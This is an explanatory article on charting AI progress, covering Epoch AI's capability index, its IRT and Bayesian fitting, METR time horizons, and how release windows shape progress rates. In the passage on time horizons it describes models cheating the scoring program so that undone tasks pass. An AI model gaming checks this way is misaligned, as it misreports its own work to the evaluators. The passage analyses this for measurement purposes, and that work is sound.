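# Measuring AI capability over time: discrete model releases, training-compute trackers and continuous updates

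## What does a chart of AI progress measure?

A chart of AI progress plots some measure of AI systems against time. Each point is usually one model, placed at its release date, and a line along the highest points represents the progress of the field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains several of the best-known charts, collects test results to show researchers, policymakers and people who work with AI how far the best systems have come. The measure may be a test result, an index that combines many test results, or the amount of computation used to train the model. Whichever measure is used, the line depends on choices that the chart rarely shows.

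### Models, releases and served systems

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a picture, a file of code) into an output. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights step by step until the outputs fit a large body of data.

A release is the public or limited launch of a named model on a stated date. That date can be less certain than a dot on a chart suggests. A table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* dates Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute, to 15 March 2023, but a later Epoch AI table gives 25 May.

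One name can also cover several models. The earlier of those two Epoch AI tables includes three snapshots of GPT-4o, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that a programmer can request by its identifier. Because it doesn't change, the same test should give the same result today as it did last year, apart from chance.

Most people use a served system rather than a bare snapshot. The system combines the weights with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, filters that block some requests, routing that may send an easy question to a cheaper model, and a limit on the computation the model may use to answer (the inference budget). A published score may not describe the whole system. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into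 working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production. The score therefore describes the weights, and a subscriber whose requests are filtered should not expect to reproduce it.

### Benchmarks, and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, commonly as a percentage. Two examples from mathematics are GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers for an American high-school competition. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, scores 82% and 3%. The smaller model ranks higher on the harder test, but both scores are so close to zero that a lucky answer or two decides the order.

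*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern as an S-shaped curve of score against capability. Models far too weak for a benchmark all score about what guessing would get, and models far too strong for it all score close to 100%, so a more capable model gets a clearly higher score only in the middle of the curve. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models have reached the top of the curve, which Epoch AI says usually takes one to three years. GPT-5, at its high setting, already scored 91% on the competition papers that GPT-4 had done badly on.

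The curve may level off well below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys or other faults. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% across its three lower tiers and 40% in its top tier, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

A benchmark becomes less precise as it nears saturation, before it stops distinguishing between models altogether. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, roughly estimates this loss using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI infers from results on many benchmarks. In the post's toy model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's top tier fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. According to the post, its curves should be treated with great caution because they rest on very simplified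 assumptions, but the direction of the effect is clear. At 100%, a benchmark can't show further improvement, so a successor far better than Astra could only equal its result on ExploitBench.

### Tracking outputs and tracking inputs

Output trackers score what models do. They include single benchmarks, indices such as the ECI, and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Of the 59 benchmarks behind the ECI, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Developers may choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking. Its own runs and the independent leaderboards are meant to offset that risk, since they include results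 whether or not they are favorable.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company with its own index, scores the same model at several levels of reasoning effort and records the cost of each. In its September results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 points at maximum effort, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A chart of scores against dates would show the two models at the same height and leave out the difference in cost.

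Input trackers record what went into a model, especially its training compute, and some count the models that exceed a given amount of compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to set a model's weights. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Training compute is an attractive measure because it has no ceiling at 100%, and an operation in 2026 is the same as an operation in 2012. But it measures resources, and two developers can get very different models out of the same amount. Developers also often keep it secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 models with downloadable weights had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including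 every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon at the 50% success rate, and none of the 35 open models had a time horizon. The audit is a single-author preprint and its sample is a selection, so these shares can't be generalized to the whole field.

### The measurement as an equation

The same preprint contains a compact statement of what a benchmark score is. In words:

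observed score = function of (capability of model *m* at time *t*; benchmark version, scaffold, inference budget, scoring rule) + error

In symbols, leaving out the subscripts that only label the score and the error:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the published score and θ is the capability it is meant to measure. The function *h* is specific to benchmark *b* and version *v*. The other terms are the prompting method or scaffold *p* (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), the inference budget *r*, the judge or scoring rule *j*, and the error ε. Costa calls the equation an accounting identity that makes the assumptions behind a trend visible, and does not estimate it from data. He adds that θ may have several dimensions, in which case no single number captures it.

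The equation is useful because each difficulty in reading a progress chart comes from a change in one of its terms. All the terms can change *Y*, but a reader can easily attribute every rise to θ.

The inference budget is the clearest example, because it can change a model's score without changing its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one snapshot, dated 29 September 2025, which scores 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its plain setting and 78% with a budget of 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) for working through the problem first. These scores come from Epoch AI, which at that time gave each setting its own ECI value, and the value was 4.4 points higher with the budget. The best models have lately gained about 14 points a year, so this difference equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier.

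Epoch AI now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all the settings tested. This is a sensible way to find the upper end of what a model can do, but a point on the chart may combine results from different settings on different tests, and so describe a configuration that nobody has run.

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales the results to put guessing at zero, and a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. It similarly adjusts the top of the scale for faulty questions. If 43% of the problems are defective, the best attainable score is 57%, and a raw 28.5% becomes 50%. When a language model marks the answers, the score can also depend on which model does the marking. Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores when the judge changed.

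Benchmarks change when their makers repair or replace questions. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected FrontierMath, only the corrected ones count towards its ECI. The time subscript on θ looks redundant for a snapshot, but it matters when a developer makes a silent update, changing a served system without announcing a new version.

### The running maximum

Most progress charts emphasise the best score so far. This is the running maximum: on any date, the highest score among all the models released up to then. A new release lifts the line if it beats every earlier one and otherwise leaves it where it was. The line can never fall, and it has the shape of a staircase. Four records from the table that Epoch AI drew up with data of 1 September 2026 show the form:

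| Release | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the two models that set the scale; the other is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.

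The top score rose by almost nine points between November and April in four steps of between one and just over three points, with GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro each setting a record along the way. Taken alone, these four data points make the rise look like a single jump. They also leave out GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points in October 2025. The size of the jumps on a chart depends partly on which releases it includes and how often developers choose to publish them.

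The flat stretches are also easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July, 161.1) and Claude Opus 5 (24 July, 161.6) came out after Claude Fable 5 and scored just below it, so the line stayed level through the summer despite two strong releases. The margins are also small relative to the uncertainty. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each score has an interval about six points wide, so the data are not precise enough to show which model is better.

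The height of a step can also change after it is first published. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported the new record with Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. Both scores were more than a point higher in the September table. Epoch AI estimates all its scores jointly, so new results for some models can change the scores of others whose own data are the same. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, and by 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index.

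### How high, how fast, and whether the pace is changing

An index shows how capable the best current models are only relative to other models. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves. A model at 162 ranks above one at 155, but the scores don't show whether either could do a particular job. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none of them, including the two leaders of its index, met the standard it set for an employee.

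The slope of the chart shows how fast the frontier is moving, and measuring it takes at least two scores on a common scale. Epoch AI finds that scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024 among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Scores for models without that feature have risen 6 points a year.

It is harder still to tell whether the pace of progress is changing, because that means comparing one slope with another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* claims a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the units. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held, a steady gain of 14 points a year would be a straight line on the index, but task length would double nearly three times a year, which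 is a steepening curve on a linear scale.

The terms of the equation also distort the three answers differently. If every model gets the same generous scaffold, worth the same number of points each time, every level on the chart is too high but the slope does not change. If scaffolds improve a little each year, the slope is too steep, but the chart shows no false acceleration. If most developers move to much larger inference budgets within a few months, every later score shifts upward at once. The old rate may resume after this step change, but a chart with only a few releases on either side of it can make it look like a lasting change of pace.

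## How are scores from different benchmarks put on one scale?

Epoch AI builds the ECI using Item Response Theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing. If one class sits an easy exam and another sits a hard one, a teacher can compare the classes fairly when a few pupils have sat both, because their results show how much harder the second exam was. IRT is a way to calculate this difference and allow for it, and Epoch AI applies it with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of exams. METR instead puts its tasks on a common scale by timing skilled people as they do them.

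### The formula behind the ECI

The method gives each model one number and each benchmark two. Ho and colleagues relate them to the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as follows:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, which on Epoch AI's scale is its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

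Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 has an expected score of 50%. A model at 160 is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Multiplying that gap by the slope gives 1, which corresponds to an expected score of 73%. A model at 170 has an expected score of 88%. The first ten points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 15, because the curve flattens as scores approach 100%.

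Real benchmarks vary a good deal in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which has the same difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
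| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 sharply, but its scores approach 100% sooner than WeirdML's. By the formula, a model at 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 should score 99%. On WeirdML, the same two models would still be almost five percentage points apart.

### How shared models link the benchmarks

For example, model P takes an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 0.1, and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, P is 20 points above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is 20 points harder. Model Q takes only the easy test and scores 50%, which puts it 20 points below P. Model R takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above P. R is therefore 30 points more capable than Q, although the two have no test in common.

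Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted all of them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

Ho and colleagues' first data set had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered fewer than one in five of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The program had to estimate 255 numbers from these scores, one for each model and two for each benchmark, so it had about five scores per number. To keep enough overlap, they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

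The links between benchmarks are reliable only if the scores behind them are. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, using the same set-up for every model, but many of the outside results came from different scaffolds. When a model has a better scaffold on one test than on another, the effect can appear in the fit as a difference in difficulty between the tests.

Benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero are also hard to place on the scale, because the results lie on the flat part of the curve and give little information about how far away its middle is. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks.

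Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so all the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Temperature scales require the same two choices, which the Celsius scale originally made by setting the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

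Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81. For its public index (ECI), Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. If it uses the same two versions, one unit of the original scale is worth about 24 ECI points. The choice of anchors changes the scores but not the ranking.

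### The move to a Bayesian model

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026, with Emilia Álvarez) gives two advantages of the statistical method that Epoch AI introduced on 4 November 2026: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

The Bayesian method uses the same formula for the expected score as the original method but estimates the numbers in it differently. The original method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. The Bayesian method draws thousands of sets, and sets that better fit the scores and the prior assumptions are drawn more often. Epoch AI publishes the average of a model's capability values across these sets as its ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval.

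The error bars in the original paper had a different meaning. Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best value until the total error of the fit had risen by 5%, and drew the bar to that point. These bars show how sensitive the fit is, but they have no probability attached. Epoch AI's tables already had 90% intervals by September 2026, before the November switch.

Epoch AI's main run draws 4,000 complete sets, so models can be compared directly. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,000 of them, the estimated probability that A is more capable is 75%. A reader can't work this out from two overlapping intervals, because the errors in the two scores may be related. For example, if both models did well on a benchmark whose difficulty is uncertain, a new estimate of that difficulty moves both scores up or down together.

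Epoch AI rescales every set to fit the two anchor models, so the anchors have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5, one of the anchors, has no interval, but its capability is still not known exactly.

The new method also models noise in more detail. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same at every expected score. In the Bayesian version, each benchmark has its own noise level, and the expected noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. A score of 94% when the formula predicts 99% is therefore much more surprising than a score of 45% when it predicts 50%.

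Epoch AI models the noise in benchmark scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore replaces scores above 99.9% with 99.9%, and scores below 0.1% with 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the index depends on how this is done.

A calculation with the published formula shows how that can happen. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points in the middle of its range, a perfect score favours an expected score of 99% over one of 90%. Raising the upper limit from 99.9% to 99.99% makes this evidence about 145 times as strong, even though the model's answers are the same. The effect should matter most for leading models, since they have the most scores near 100%.

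Epoch AI's current rule for including a model guards against part of this problem. In June 2026, a model needed results on at least four benchmarks. It now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after the adjustment for guessing and faulty questions, so perfect scores on easy tests are no longer enough to qualify. But once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the perfect ones.

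### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The ECI infers difficulty from the scores of models. METR measures it with a clock. Skilled people do a task, most often a piece of software work, and the time they need becomes the length of the task. METR then runs a model on tasks of many lengths, records its successes and failures, and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

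$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t))$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log *H* replacing capability and log *t* replacing difficulty. Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of task length adds 1 to log *t*.

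A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.6 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. Its chance rises to 77% on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter, and falls to 23% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, is about 12 minutes. Another model with the same 50% horizon but twice the steepness would have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a difference that could matter a lot to someone who needs reliable work.

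A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works, so it depends on which humans METR timed. If they had all worked twice as fast, every task and every horizon would be half as long, but the ratios between models' horizons would be the same.

The method becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the tasks. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a value of at least 16 hours. As with saturation on an ordinary benchmark, the problem is that too few tasks are long enough for the model to fail. The 50% point then lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and its position depends heavily on the steepness of the curve. For example, if a model succeeds on 60% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon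 is about 13 hours with a steepness of 0.6 and about 20 hours with a steepness of 0.3.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model may get the scoring program to accept a task it hasn't done, and METR then has to decide how to count the run. Suppose a model's ten runs on eight-hour tasks included four honest successes, three honest failures and three passes by cheating. The success rate would be 70% if the cheated runs counted as successes, 40% if they counted as failures and 57% if METR left them out. With a steepness of 0.6, those rates imply horizons of roughly 21, 5 and 11 hours. METR faced this choice when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it said its figures were not robust.

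The best way to score cheated runs depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting them as failures gives the rate at which the model completed tasks without cheating. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do those tasks properly.

### Why published scores change

Epoch AI fits all ECI values jointly, so they change whenever it adds data. The index had 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and now has 59. GPT-5.6 Sol's value rose from 161.1 in the table of 1 September to 162 in a summary of 16 September on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page.

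Larger shifts appear over a longer period. The table below compares three values from the original paper with those in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. The paper's values are converted to ECI points using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at its high setting as anchors.

| Model | Original paper, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
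| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The conversion is rough, because the original paper scored particular settings of each model, while Epoch AI now takes the best result across settings. Even so, the measured gap between o1-mini and o1 doubled, from about 3 points in the first edition to 6 in the later one.

Time horizon estimates are also revised. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a March 2026 correction that cut the values of recent models by up to 20%, which also changed the gap between them and earlier models.

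METR moved from version 1.0 of its measure to version 1.1 in January 2026. If the new version had made every horizon 10% longer, for example, a reader could convert old values by multiplying them by 1.1. Costa tested for such a constant factor using the seven systems that have a value in both versions. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the new values against those of the old ones, where a slope of 1 would mean that a constant factor is enough.

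The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models that differ by a factor of 2 in version 1.0 therefore differ by a factor of about 2.3 in version 1.1, and a factor of 8 becomes about 12. A chart that takes its early points from version 1.0 and its late ones from version 1.1 mixes two scales that space the same models differently.

This result rests on only seven systems, and the lower end of the interval is very close to 1. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produces the effect. But he calculates that a comparison of this size has only a 63% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as large as the one he found. Detecting a 10% departure reliably would take about 31 shared systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. The evidence is good enough to reject joining the two versions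 without a check, but it doesn't provide a reliable formula for converting between them.

Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he transformed the scores with the inverse of the logistic curve, the line relating them had a slope of 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that a simple shift in difficulty would produce. The slope was 1.312 with the raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms, so the same scores support different conclusions depending on the scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a close statistical relationship wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

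To improve the links between benchmark versions, Costa proposes that the makers of a new version test a panel of models on both the old and the new one, choosing models from different developers that cover the whole range of earlier scores. He also cites CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing, which has combined an IRT model with fixed scaffolds and token budgets. Fixing these removes some of the differences in test conditions that a purely statistical link would have to account for.

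### Does a point have a fixed size?

ECI points are arbitrary but harmlessly so, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this but makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. Critics of such scales reply that the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve, and that benchmark scores can't confirm it.

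A change of scale makes the objection precise. Replace each ECI value *C* by a new number *E*, which doubles every 5 points:

$$E = 2^{(C-130)/5}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now at 1, GPT-5 is at 16 and a model with an ECI of 160 is at 64. If *F* is the difficulty of a benchmark after the same conversion, the formula for the expected score becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{E^p}{E^p + F^p}, \qquad p = \frac{5\alpha}{\ln 2}$$

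This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over the other. Yet the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150 on the first scale, and four times as large on the second.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the ranking, because both scales put the models in the same order. The logistic scale also has a definite meaning on any one benchmark, where a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Because the factor differs between benchmarks, there is no single answer to how much better ten points makes a model.

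The main attraction of the time horizon is its familiar unit. A commenter on the launch post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability because it uses more data, and more kinds of data. The only disadvantage the commenter sees is that people can't immediately interpret its axis.

Measuring capability in hours doesn't determine the spacing of the scale either. A model that goes from 8 hours to 16 has gained as much capability as the whole field did in reaching 8 if every hour counts equally, but only as much as an early model that went from one minute to two if every doubling counts equally. METR's results are compatible with both interpretations.

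The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon. In the fitted line, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives. So equal steps in the scores, which come from a logistic curve, correspond roughly to equal numbers of doublings in human time. This was not guaranteed, and it is a good reason to treat the two measures as versions of one scale, but it doesn't show that a doubling is the right unit of capability. Claims about which of two models is ahead are therefore much safer than claims about the shape of a curve, such as whether progress is linear or exponential.

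### One number for several skills

A second objection is that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they chose one for simplicity. A model that is excellent in one field and poor in others may get a low ECI.

Ho and colleagues checked how much accuracy their simplification loses by predicting each score from the fitted numbers. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Much of the difference between models is therefore common to many tests. The remaining errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.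 Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities.

Epoch AI responds by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. These use the general scale, so a mathematics score of 160 means that a model performs on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The separate scores can reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's September summary, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software. Astra scores 170 in mathematics.

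The general score also depends on the mix of tests. If Epoch AI added several hard software benchmarks, models strong at software would gain on the general index, even if they had not changed. A two-point lead like Astra's is small enough for the choice of tests to matter.

A single scale fails more clearly when it includes humans. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Giving the person and the model one capability score each can't fit both results, because the person's score would have to be higher than the model's to match ARC-AGI and lower to match GPQA.

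*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, one for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum:

$$\text{expected score} = g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{b,k}\,\theta_{m,k} - d_b\right)$$

Here θ stands for the abilities, *a* for the weights, *d* for the difficulty and *g* for the score that guessing would earn. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model works through on its own), and legacy question answering (mostly old, largely saturated tests). On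 this version, the leading models score above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts are still ahead on the abstract puzzles.

The extra detail requires a lot of data, but only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the program arrived at two different sets of axes. All the runs agreed on one set only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that a new model in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, is probably better than the one before it. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

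The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does, which is evidence for more than one dimension. But the comparison includes the human groups and the puzzles on which people and models differ most, so it doesn't show how much four axes would improve a ranking of models alone. The second assumption builds some improvement over time into the result, which matters when measuring progress. Epoch AI's own fit doesn't use release dates.

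A recent model's position on the legacy axis comes entirely from the assumptions about model families. The eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely have no results from any leading model, and most of the older models tested on them already scored around 90%. The researchers therefore left the axis out of their forecasts, and they suggest running the old benchmarks on current models to fill the gap.

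## How do separate releases become a rate of progress?

A rate of progress is a gain in score divided by the time it took. A new record comes along only every few weeks or months, so the result depends heavily on which two dates a reader chooses. These three windows use the scores in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026:

| Window | First model | Last model | Gain in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
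| 7 August to 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 October to 11 December 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 4.8 | 27 |
| 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 12.5 | 15 |

GPT-5 Pro was a small step, and the next two records were larger steps. Two months is too short for such differences to average out, so the first two rows don't show that progress sped up fifteenfold in October.

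Moving the ends of a window by a day can affect the rate as much as changing its length substantially. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, the best score was 150.3. On 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, it was 161.7, a rate of 27 points a year. If the window starts one day later and ends one day earlier, the rate falls to 13 because the window excludes both models' jumps. A window that runs from one record to another is fairer because it contains as many jumps as waits, but it always ends on the day of a jump. If the third window in the table is extended to 13 August 2026, the date of the newest release Epoch AI had scored, the rate drops from 15 to 12 because no model had beaten Fable 5 by then.

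Errors in the scores also distort the rate more over short periods. The 90% intervals of recent leaders are about four to six points wide, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. If the errors in two scores are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Over a full year, that makes the rate uncertain by about 2 points a year. Over two months, converting the gap to an annual rate multiplies the same error by six, to about 13 points a year, which is nearly as large as the trend.

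### Four ways to prepare the same releases

Fitting a line through many releases makes the estimated rate of progress less dependent on any two of them, but it requires deciding what counts as a data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares the same scores in four ways to check whether its conclusions depend on that decision.

| Preparation | Data points | What carries the most weight |
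|---|---|---|
| State of the art at release | Every model that scored strictly higher than all earlier releases | Periods with many records, however small the gains |
| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | The periods in which these three companies launched most often |
| Daily maximum | Every day, with the best score reached by then | Models that stayed at the top for a long time |
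| Daily interpolated | Every day, on a straight line from one record to the next | Long gaps between records, treated as steady progress |

Researchers can estimate a rate of progress from one point per record-setting model or from the highest score on each day. Epoch AI and METR usually use the first method. The two methods can give the same model very different weight. The September table has 18 records between March 2023 and June 2026, so GPT-4 is one of 18 points under the first method. But GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, so it supplies about 30% of the data under the second.

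A list of mainline releases includes models that set no record. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out in November 2025 and scored slightly below GPT-5, which was already three months old. Including them makes progress that autumn look slower than it does in a list of records. Because the list is restricted to three companies, it would also leave out a record set by, for example, a Chinese developer.

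The two daily methods differ only between records. On 28 October 2025, halfway between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the daily maximum is 150.3 and the interpolated value is 151.7. The interpolated value depends on a model that came out three weeks later, so nobody could have calculated it at the time. Interpolation therefore works for past periods but can't provide values for the days since the latest record.

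The choice of data preparation changes the rate by less than one point a year here, whereas changing the window moved it by 25 points. From 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026, a least-squares line through the eight records rises 16.7 points a year. The same fit gives 16.8 points with the daily maximum and 17.6 with daily interpolation. All three rates are higher than the 15 points calculated from the first and last models alone, because the fit also uses the models in between. Epoch AI likewise reports that its main conclusions held under all four preparations.

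Weighting also matters when Epoch AI checks a fitted curve against later releases. Suppose a curve is off by 1 point for each of eight releases in a busy quarter and by 4 points for the only release in a quiet quarter. The root mean square error is 1.6 points if each release counts equally, because eight of the nine releases come from the busy quarter, and 2.9 points if each quarter counts equally. When its data points are releases, Epoch AI calculates the error both ways, so that a burst of launches doesn't determine which curve appears to fit best.

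### What a faster release schedule adds

Epoch AI says it interpolates because more frequent releases would otherwise, by themselves, look like faster progress. The effect is easy to see with invented companies whose underlying capability grows by exactly 15 points a year and that release their best current model on a fixed schedule.

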